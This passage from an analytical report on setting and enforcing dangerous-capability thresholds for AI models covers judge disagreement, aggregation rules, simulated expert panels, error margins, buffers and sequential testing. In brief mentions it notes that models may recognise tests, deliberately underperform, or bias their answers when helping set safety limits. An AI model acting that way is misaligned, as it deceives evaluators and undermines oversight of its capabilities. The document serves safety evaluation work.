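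Alpha for this quality was −0.203, which means ratings of the same response differed by about 20% more than ratings drawn at random from the whole set. This can happen when judges have consistent but different standards, because two ratings of the same response always come from different psychiatrists, while two drawn at random sometimes come from the same one and are therefore closer together.

These ratings are good evidence that the disagreement wasn't just noise, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't have removed it. Jafari and colleagues call it irreducible, which seems too strong. The rating combined the factual question of whether a response says it comes from an AI with the question of whether it should. The psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the factual question almost every time. Asking the two questions separately wouldn't settle whether a response should say this, but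 it would show that the dispute was about one specific rule, and a developer could then decide whether to adopt it.

Other parts of the study are less convincing. The low ICCs may partly reflect how similar the responses were, since all three psychiatrists gave fairly high average ratings, between 3.6 and 4.2. Jafari and colleagues also describe the strictest psychiatrist as seeing more harm than the others because she gave the highest harm ratings. But they say in one place that 5 is the best rating on every scale, which would mean she saw the least harm, and in another that a higher harm rating means more harm.

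Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. A second rating some weeks later would help separate noise from lasting differences between psychiatrists, and organisers of a cut-score panel could likewise have judges rate a sample of items twice.

### Close agreement with one strict judge

Experts on dangerous capabilities can agree much better than this. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing dangerous capabilities across models, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well models resisted repeated attempts to extract dangerous information, and 50 single responses for how usable any harmful content was. Their ICCs were 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the single responses, and their alphas were 0.80 and 0.82.

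Even so, one expert was steadily stricter than the other two:

| Average score out of 100 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to extraction | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| Usability of harmful content | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 |

If a developer required an average of 60 for resistance, these conversations would pass on either of the first two experts' marks and fail on the third's. The agreement statistics are high because the 11-point gap between experts is small compared with the differences in quality between conversations. But a pass-fail result depends only on which side of the cut score the average falls, so the same gap could change it.

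Researchers can estimate strictness by adding a term for it to the one-parameter model of item response theory. This is a *many-facet Rasch model*, and for a judge who either gives or withholds credit it has this form:

P(credit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty − severity)))

Suppose a model's ability is 1 unit above a task's difficulty. A lenient judge with a severity of −0.5 would give the model credit about 82% of the time, and a strict judge with a severity of 0.5 about 62% of the time. Once researchers know each judge's severity, they can work out the score a judge of average severity would have given.

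Correcting for severity makes sense when different judges mark different AI models, because a model shouldn't look weak just because it got a strict judge. It is much less helpful for setting a cut score, because it treats the strict judge as mistaken when her strictness may be a considered opinion about how much resistance is enough. The statistical model also gives each judge a single level of severity across all items, so it would describe the OECD's two camps reasonably well but not judges who are strict about different things.

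The AI model that did most of the scoring ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts' average, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for usable harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. A threshold of 60 based on the experts' marks would be far too easy to reach if applied to the AI judge's resistance scores.

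### Whether to require an alpha of 0.80

Caban's minimum level of alpha depends on what a score is for: 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for tests of safety or bias, and 0.80 for scoring that determines whether a developer can deploy a model. The 0.67 minimum comes from Krippendorff, who also treated 0.80 as the standard for reliable conclusions. Caban presents the levels for safety and deployment as proposals.

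There is a good case for requiring evaluations to report how well their judges agree. If two qualified people often give different marks to the same answer, a model can pass or fail because of who marked it. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He didn't choose the papers to represent the field, so the share may be different elsewhere, but readers of those 26 papers can't tell how much the scores depend on who gave them.

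Researchers can use a minimum level of agreement to decide which claims to weaken, as Caban did when checking his own work. He and three AI models independently classified all the papers. They agreed well on which statistic each paper reported, with an alpha of 0.83, but their alpha on whether and how the paper had misused it was only 0.54, below even his minimum for exploratory work. He therefore bases his main argument on the first result and gives a range for the second, with between 61% and 84% of the papers falling short.

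Requiring an alpha of 0.80 for deployment has several problems. The experts who scored resistance for Jin and colleagues had an alpha of 0.800, but the 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 0.85, so it is unclear whether they met the standard. A rule would have to specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach 0.80. A developer could also raise alpha by adding very good and very bad answers that all the judges mark alike, without improving agreement on answers near the pass-fail threshold. The developer could also raise it by choosing judges with similar views or letting judges talk until they agreed, as Li and Wu's teachers did.

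The more basic objection is that judges can agree and all be wrong. Caban himself writes that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion". His example is a program that marks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It gives full marks to "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Many benchmarks for AI agents use fixed rules like this, so there is no second judge to disagree.

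A minimum alpha is therefore most useful as a reason to reject a score. If qualified judges can't agree on which answers are correct, a developer shouldn't use their marks to show that a model is safe, and 0.80 is a reasonable minimum. For the panel that sets the cut, publishing each judge's cut from before and after discussion, along with the judge's assumptions, would be more informative than reporting alpha. A high alpha would not show whether the panel had judged the danger correctly. If every expert on a biology panel had trained in the same few laboratories, they might agree almost perfectly and share the same mistaken idea of what a novice can do.

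## How to combine experts who disagree

Suppose seven experts propose cut scores of 40, 42, 45, 48, 70, 72 and 75% for a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The mean is 56%, which is at least 8 points from every expert's figure. The mean without the highest and lowest figures (a *trimmed mean*) is 55.4%, and the median is 48%. The most cautious choice is the lowest figure, 40%. A model that scores 50% is above the cut if the median or the lowest figure is used, but below it if either mean is used, so whether the model gets extra safeguards could depend on the rule.

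The rules also react differently when one judge changes their mind:

| Rule | Original panel | Judge at 48 moves to 70 | Judge at 40 moves to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Median | 48% | 70% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.4% | 59.8% | 55.4% |
| Lowest figure | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Taking the mean works well when all the judges are estimating the same thing and their errors are random. These judges form two camps with nobody between 48% and 70%, so random error is unlikely to explain their disagreement. If any of them is right, the mean of 56% is wrong by at least 8 points and at most 19. Its maximum error is still smaller than that of the lowest figure, which could be 35 points too low.

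The median protects a panel from one careless or stubborn member, because it doesn't matter how far that member's judgment is from the others. When the panel splits into two camps, though, taking the median amounts to a majority vote. The median is 48% here only because the lower camp has four members and the higher camp has three.

Organisers trim the extremes to remove mistakes, but trimming achieves almost nothing in this panel because the judges at 40 and 75 are close to others in their own groups. It can also do harm if one judge differs from the rest for a good reason, such as being the only one who has watched novices use a model in a laboratory.

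Using the lowest figure makes sense if every judge is competent and missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm. But it lets one judge control the result, and the lowest figure tends to fall as the panel grows. If judges' figures followed a normal curve with a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the lowest of seven would typically be about 36% and the lowest of 30 about 25%.

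A developer can choose the degree of caution more deliberately by comparing the harm of a cut that is too high with the harm of one that is too low. Suppose each of the seven judges is equally likely to be right, and each point too high does *k* times as much harm as each point too low. The best cut is then the lowest figure for which at least 1 / (*k* + 1) of the judges gave that figure or a lower one. If both errors are equally harmful, that share is a half and the best cut is the median, 48%. If a cut that is too high is five times as harmful, the share is a sixth and the best cut is 42%. The judges' lowest figure is best only if a cut that is too high is at least six times as harmful.

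The median describes a typical expert's risk estimate well, but it can hide the high estimates that matter most. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If nine out of ten experts said 0.3% and the other said 30%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean about 3.3%. Someone who thought each expert equally likely to be right should plan for 3.3%, because expected harm depends on the mean probability.

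The combined estimate also depends on whether the organisers average the experts' answers before or after multiplying the steps together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 50% chance of success while another gives each 10%. Their overall chances are 12.5% and 0.1%, which average 6.3%. If the organisers average the experts at each step first, they get 30% per step, or 2.7% overall. Murray and colleagues avoided averaging at each step in their December 2025 risk models by running each simulation with a single expert's answers and pooling the results afterwards, which also preserves the experts' disagreement in the final distribution.

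### Discussion before the arithmetic

Organisers can try to reduce disagreement before they combine the experts' estimates. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts independently write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low figures, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the estimates converge or the planned rounds run out. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

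Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to the most senior person on the panel. The rounds also let people correct misunderstandings, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their three-round study of 272 AI experts. For example, if the seven judges had assumed different numbers of attempts per question, the organisers could tell them the real number, and some would have good reason to revise their figures.

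Some misunderstandings can remain after all the rounds. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm, so two experts could converge on the same probability while imagining different disasters.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the Cybench workshop used, doesn't require experts to agree. They investigate the question and make a private estimate, discuss it as a group, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates, however far apart they are. Each estimate includes a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

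Experts don't necessarily treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine human experts in their ransomware study gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across individual experts, so some were apparently just as confident when their guesses were far from the group's average.

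There is reasonable evidence that structured rounds can improve accuracy. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They cautioned that laboratory versions of Delphi differed from real ones. A panel setting an AI threshold is also worse off than most laboratory groups, because nobody can check its answer afterwards.

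Convergence alone is much weaker evidence. Li and Wu's teachers ended up almost unanimous, although their average had hardly moved. Lorenz and Fritz found something similar when they ran Delphi panels of language models, giving each panellist a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before discussion and only 0.5 afterwards. The same persona running on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. The personas saw no new evidence, only each other's arguments, so their agreement doesn't show that they had become more accurate.

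Discussion may also fail to bring experts closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. An average of about 10% would have represented neither group. But the participants did identify near-term questions whose answers would change their minds, and those questions are more useful to a developer than a forced compromise.

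### Weighting experts by how well they do

Organisers can also give more weight to experts who have shown they make good estimates. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's *classical model*. Experts answer *seed questions*, whose true answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in those intervals.

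The test of calibration compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, over *N* questions:

statistic = 2 × N × sum of [s × ln(s / p)]

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large. Suppose there are ten seed questions, and Expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. A's statistic is about 0.9 and the calibration score is 0.83. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half of the true answers fall outside B's range. B's statistic is about 10.6 and the calibration score is 0.014.

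Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Even if B's information score were twice A's, A would get about 97% of the combined weight. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it. An expert therefore gains little by giving narrow ranges that are often wrong.

Critics question whether a good record on the seed questions predicts accuracy on other questions. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that early tests made the method look better than it was by scoring the weights on the same questions used to set them. When he tested the weights on other questions, he found no reliable advantage over equal weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used part of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in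 26 of 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and information. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration on the test questions was worse than with equal weights. That could be a bad trade-off when assessing a dangerous capability, because a narrow range that misses the true value gives false reassurance.

The weights may also make little difference. In a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, 22 experts used Cooke's model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and Fritz later reanalysed the data and found that, for 2050 under high warming, the published performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight median.

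Good seed questions for AI are hard to find, but there are some candidates. Organisers could show experts the Cybench scores of 19 AI systems and ask them to predict the score of a twentieth, as Lorenz and Fritz did with language models. They could ask how often an older model would solve a particular virology question in ten attempts. They could also ask experts to predict the results of laboratory trials before they come out, and Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions for cybersecurity trials. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have been a hard test, since far fewer novices succeeded than its designers had planned.

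Murray and colleagues also tried an easier check on one of their expert reviewers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities he was to review, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. His objections show that he was paying attention and knew the field, but not how well he could estimate the effects of AI.

An expert could predict benchmark scores very well and still be wrong about what novices can do with a model, so seed questions should be as close as possible to the judgement that matters. Seed questions also can't settle a dispute about how much help counts as "significant", because that question has no known answer. Weighting wouldn't necessarily remove the gap between the camps either. If the judges at 48 and 72 earned weights of 70% and 30% and everyone else got none, the weighted mean would be 55.2%, which is still between the camps.

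### Language models as judges

Because experts are scarce and expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) compared ten lecturers with five language models on a 120-question exam for second-year medical students. Both panels received training material, the correct answers and the students' past grades, and estimated how borderline students would do on each question. The average cut score was 69.13% for the lecturers and 68.94% for the models.

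The lecturers' cut scores ranged from 59.23% to 81.21%, while the models' ranged only from 66.18% to 72.15%. The models' estimates also correlated somewhat more closely with the questions' actual difficulty (0.552 against 0.437). After an adjustment for measurement error, the same 52 of 73 students passed under both panels' cut scores.

The identical pass list adds little to the evidence, because the adjusted cuts of 64.67% and 64.48% both require 78 correct answers on a 120-question exam. Luck also partly explains why the averages were so close. The lecturers' panel had a standard error of 2.33 points, so even two panels of similar lecturers would typically differ by two or three points.

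Kassab ran each model only once and warns that the models may agree because their training data is similar. The paper is also inconsistent about which models took part, calling one both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. More importantly, borderline medical students are familiar and well documented, which isn't true of borderline AI models. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for using language models to help set school exams than for using them to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

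Murray and colleagues' simulated cybersecurity experts were closer to that task. Each was a language model with one of five detailed personas, and the researchers averaged their estimates. They did four checks beforehand:

1. They had the simulated experts predict, from the descriptions of Cybench tasks, how long each task took the fastest human team. The predictions reflected the tasks' difficulty.
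2. They checked that the estimated danger rose as the hardest task a model could solve became harder, which it did overall.
3. They changed the attackers' skill and the target's defences, and the estimates moved in the right direction.
4. They compared the results with those of two groups of human experts, and the simulated experts closely matched one of them.

These results are encouraging, but they mostly show that the estimates are coherent. An estimator that always doubled the true effect of AI could pass the first three checks. Matching one human group is also weak evidence when the groups disagree, and the simulated experts seem to have matched the group with the lower estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the workshop with other models, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the higher group on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 was about 13 points from that group, mostly above it. The choice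 of model could therefore determine which group's estimates the simulated panel matches.

In the full ransomware study, the simulated experts gave much lower quantities than the humans. They also sometimes estimated that a model able to solve a harder task would help criminals less, although the instructions specified that it could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues tried a second round, but it didn't significantly improve the estimates.

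Lorenz and Fritz provide better evidence of accuracy because they used questions with known answers. They hid one result at a time from tables of benchmark scores and asked panels of language models to predict it. The two leading models' predictions were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the benchmarks and AI systems, the predictions became almost useless. Even with the names, the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

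The most serious risk is that simulated judges all make the same mistake. If *n* judges' errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.8, five judges are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and 100 judges to only 1.25. Running more personas on the same model adds very little information, but it can make the result look far more certain. The extra personas can also outweigh the human judges. If a developer expanded the seven-judge panel with five personas whose estimates were all 45%, the median would fall from 48% to 45% and the mean from 56% to 51.4%.

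In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also worry that the models making the estimates are built much like the models being assessed. If language models generally underestimate what language models can do, every simulated judge will share the error. More capable models might also recognise that they are helping to set a safety limit and bias their answers. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but they want more validation and human oversight.

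A safer use of simulated experts is to test the questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, one question gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The researchers wanted the size of a payment when a victim pays, but most of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A developer could do this at little cost and without trusting the models' final numbers.

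### Reporting more than one number

A panel that remains divided could report a band from 40 to 75% instead of a single cut score. All seven judges would agree that a model scoring 35% falls below the standard and that one scoring 80% meets it. At 60%, four judges would say the model meets the standard and three would disagree. The developer could then require more testing for any score within the band, as Anthropic did for scores between its rule-out and rule-in thresholds. But a 35-point band may include most of the models that anyone is worried about, so the developer also needs to decide what to do if further testing is inconclusive.

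Separate cuts for the two camps would be more informative. The lower camp's average is about 44% and the higher camp's is about 72%. Suppose the lower camp worries about help with a single laboratory step and the higher camp only about help with the whole process. The organisers should first check which kind of help the capability threshold covers. If it covers only help with the whole process, the lower camp has been judging a different standard and should estimate again. If the wording is unclear, whoever is responsible for the threshold should choose a meaning and publish the reason.

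The camps might instead agree on the standard but disagree about a fact, such as whether novices can spot a model's mistakes. A trial could help settle that. Before it starts, each camp should say what result would change its threshold and by how much, so that neither can easily explain away an unwelcome result.

The developer still needs a cut score while it waits for the trial. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions, even though rougher estimates are enough for deciding which protections to work on first. For the seven judges, the lower camp's 44% is a sensible interim cut when a false alarm would lead only to extra safeguards. It is nearly as cautious as the lowest figure but doesn't depend on a single judge. The developer should publish the cut with all seven original figures, the evidence that would justify changing it and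 a date for review. If 44% proves too strict, the developer has a good reason to pay for the trial rather than look for a more convenient way to average the judges.

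## How much room for error a threshold needs

Even when a panel agrees on a cut score, a model can score on the wrong side of it. The developer may then clear a dangerous model (a *miss*) or restrict a harmless one (a *false alarm*). How far below the cut a model should have to score before release depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

### When to clear a model

Let *p* be the probability, after all the testing, that the model is dangerous. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is the better choice when

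p × cost of a miss < (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

p < cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If a miss is 5 times as bad, the limit is 1/6, as in the contrasting-groups method. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%, and hardly any test could provide that much assurance.

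Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to estimate the absolute cost of an epidemic. But people disagree about the ratio by far more than a factor of 20. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives some support to both sides. It argues that severe harms call for precaution before the evidence is clear, but also that decisions to give up AI's benefits need significant evidence.

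Part of the dispute is factual. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which the company can measure. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm, extra monitoring does 2 and a halt does 40. If monitoring would prevent the harm from a miss, it is justified when the chance of danger is above about 2%. If only a halt would prevent it, the chance must be above about 29%. A 10% chance of danger would therefore justify monitoring where monitoring is enough, but would not justify a halt where only a halt would work.

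### A score of 54% and a cut of 60%

Suppose the cut is 60% and a model scores 54%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for how much such a score would vary if the developer had drawn different questions of the same kind:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

On 50 items, the standard error is about 7 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, or 65.6%. This bound is above the cut, so the test doesn't rule the capability out. On 400 items, the standard error is 2.5 points and the upper bound is 58.1%, so the same score does rule it out. If the cut were exact, the developer would need about 190 items to rule out the capability at this score.

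The cut is uncertain too. If its standard error, which comes from the spread of the judges' figures, is 4 points, the two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.5² + 4²) = 4.7 points

| Test | Combined standard error | Margin needed | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, exact cut | 7.0 points | 11.6 points | 6 points |
| 400 items, exact cut | 2.5 points | 4.1 points | 6 points |
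| 400 items, uncertain cut | 4.7 points | 7.8 points | 6 points |

The margin is again too small in the last row, and adding items would not fix this. Even with an unlimited number of items, the uncertainty in the cut alone would require a margin of 6.6 points. If the developer kept the 400 items, it would need a little over twice as many independent judges.

All of this assumes the items are independent. Test writers often break that assumption by asking several questions about the same laboratory protocol, since a model that misunderstands the protocol may get all of them wrong. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. If that were true of the 400 items here, the upper bound would be 66.3%, slightly worse than with 50 independent items.

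Asking the model each question several times helps less than adding questions, because it reduces only the random variation in individual answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four answers per question then halve the variance, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of it. Under similar conditions, unlimited repeats of the 50-item test would still leave the upper bound at 60.7%.

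The formula is also unreliable on short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, which works better with few items. For a score of 54% on 50 items, the Wilson upper bound is 65.1%, compared with 65.6% with the original formula, so the choice hardly matters here.

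When a model fails every item, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might succeed on further attempts. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at a 10% success rate in writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. A model exactly at that threshold must make 29 independent attempts before its chance of failing all of them falls below 5%.

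A 95% bound also doesn't mean that the model has only a 5% chance of being dangerous. Suppose 5% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would score as low as this model did. If the developer thought beforehand that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance is now about 0.7%. If the developer had started at 80%, perhaps because the previous model was already dangerous, the chance is now 20%. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting a harmless one, the developer should clear the model in the first case and restrict it in the second, despite the identical score.

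### What more questions cannot fix

A test can also underestimate a model if the testers fail at *capability elicitation*, which means finding the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's best performance. Google DeepMind's paper recommends matching the effort of a motivated attacker and testing a version of the model without safeguards that suppress its abilities. It cites researchers who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. If better elicitation would raise the model in the example from 54% to 62%, even a 10,000-item test without it would give a score about 8 percentage points too low.

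This error makes models look weaker than they are, so it doesn't average out, and a developer has to add an allowance for it to the margin. If attackers could plausibly gain another 5 points, the margin in the last row of the table grows from 7.8 to 12.8 points, and a model has to score below about 47% to be cleared.

Nobody has a good way to set that allowance. The DeepMind paper discusses putting in more effort than an attacker would, but describes this as probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open. An Anthropic employee conceded "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests when commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about its 2024 safety policy. The employee argued that the models were too far from the thresholds for this to matter. That defence is reasonable when the distance is very large, but the company had to estimate the distance from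 the same tests.

Models can also improve after release, when somebody builds better tools around them. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers therefore need a large margin before they can rely on a model's inability to cause harm. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again when a new tool appears, and withdraw it if necessary. If the company has let people download the model, the original margin has to be enough for as long as anyone uses it.

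Models may also recognise tests or deliberately underperform. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

### Buffers in score, compute or months

The margins described so far protect against misjudging the tested model. A safety buffer also has to cover progress until the next test, because developers can't test constantly. According to the DeepMind paper, developers set these buffers in months or in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. To notice when a model is one buffer short of the threshold, developers need some tasks below the dangerous level. Gekker and colleagues recommend measuring within a margin of that level as well as at it.

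A buffer in score is the easiest to apply, but ten points might take a year of progress or a single new model. A buffer in compute is easier to plan around because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full reassessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition had been met, so a reassessment could still come late.

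Measuring compute can also miss progress that comes from better tools or later training. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has a similar problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common limit on AI capability based partly on perplexity. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that improvements after the first stage of training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

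A buffer in months is closest to what the developer needs, which is time to prepare safeguards, but it depends on a forecast. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months. The level that should trigger action is then:

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(months to cover / doubling time)

If the dangerous level is eight hours, capability doubles every four months, and tests are six months apart, the trigger should be 8 / 2^1.5, or about 2.8 hours. If the developer also needs three months to build safeguards, the trigger falls to 1.7 hours. A developer that instead set the trigger at half the dangerous level, four hours, could test a model at 3.5 hours, do nothing, and have a model at almost ten hours six months later. If the forecast doubling time were three months instead of four, the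 trigger for the full nine months would be one hour.

Companies have often been less specific than this. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* attributes the February 2026 revision partly to growing uncertainty about when models cross dangerous thresholds. That uncertainty is a good reason for a larger buffer. The new risk reports, due every three to six months, create one only if the company acts before a model reaches the threshold.

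Outsiders also can't tell whether a buffer is large enough if the company hasn't said how much risk it accepts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on this point in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and all of them got less than 25%.

The right buffer may also depend on how people use the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes basing it on the product of effective training compute, the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. If a company connects a model to more systems and its reach rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the product becomes six times as large, although the model hasn't changed. The proposal also sets a minimum for reach, so a company can't treat a powerful model as harmless just because it is isolated for now. Multiplying the three numbers is fairly arbitrary, but recalculating the buffer when the model's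 access changes is sensible.

A developer that is short of time can gain some by slowing down. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company said the delay was a precaution to give it time to improve security and alignment standards, and that no incident had prompted it.

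### Stopping a test early

Testing is expensive when experts have to mark each answer or a single task takes a model many hours. *Sequential testing* reduces the cost by checking the result after each item and stopping once it is clearly above or below the cut. The best-known version is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The developer first chooses one score on each side of the cut, such as 55% for a model it would want to clear and 65% for one it would want to catch. It then tracks how likely the model's answers are at a true score of 65% relative to 55%, using a ratio that starts at 1. It multiplies the ratio by 0.65 / 0.55, or about 1.18, after each correct answer and by 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78, after each wrong one. To keep both kinds of error to about 5% at the two chosen scores, it restricts the model if the ratio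 reaches 19 and clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

A test of fixed length would need about 257 items for the same error rates. The sequential test usually needs fewer, by an amount that depends on the model's true score:

| True score | Average number of items, approximately |
|---|---|
| 30% | 25 |
| 55% | 125 |
| 60% | 205 |
| 80% | 35 |

The saving is greatest for models far from the cut. For models near the cut, some runs will take longer than the fixed test, so the developer should set a maximum length and treat a model that reaches that length as not ruled out. The saving is small when a computer can mark hundreds of short answers in a few minutes.

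The developer has to choose the stopping rule beforehand. If it checked the ordinary 95% bound after every item and stopped the first time the bound fell below 60%, a dangerous model would have many chances to pass through an unlucky run of wrong answers. The items should come in random order, because a test that starts with the hard ones could clear a model too soon. Stopping early also makes it harder to spot a model that fails easy tasks but solves the most dangerous ones, because there are fewer answers to examine.

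### Whether wide margins cost too much

The main objection to wide margins is that they restrict more harmless models. The DeepMind paper notes that security measures are often costly and can hold back beneficial uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a compute threshold set below the level of today's leading models would be the most cautious choice but might create unnecessary regulatory burdens. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026 hurt its competitive position. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that companies that put safety first don't fall behind.

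The decision rule shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose a wider margin would restrict another 100 models, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. If five of those models are dangerous, the wider margin prevents 100 units of harm and causes 95, so it is better. If four are dangerous, it prevents 80 and causes 96, so the narrower margin is better.

Developers can also count the same caution more than once. With the seven judges from the previous section, the best cut was 42% if setting it too high was five times as harmful as setting it too low. That cut already allows for the greater harm of missing a dangerous model. If a developer then subtracted the full 12.8-point margin, it would clear only models that scored below about 29%, although no judge proposed a cut below 40%. It would be better to estimate the uncertainty in the cut, the score and the elicitation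 separately, combine these estimates into one probability that the model is dangerous, and apply the five-to-one harm ratio once.

Supporters of wide margins can reply that a needless restriction is easier to correct than an unsafe release. A developer can lift the restriction after more testing, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases but give it greater confidence to move forward safely. The reply is strong when a restriction is brief or does little harm, but weaker when a halt lasts for months, because patients can't recover the time they lose waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to develop.

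A developer that finds its margins too wide can often narrow them by paying for a better test. In the example with an exact cut, increasing the test from 50 questions to 400 reduced the margin from 11.6 points to 4.1. Adding 350 good questions would probably cost much less than holding back a harmless model for several months.

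## What evidence a threshold needs before it can gate deployment

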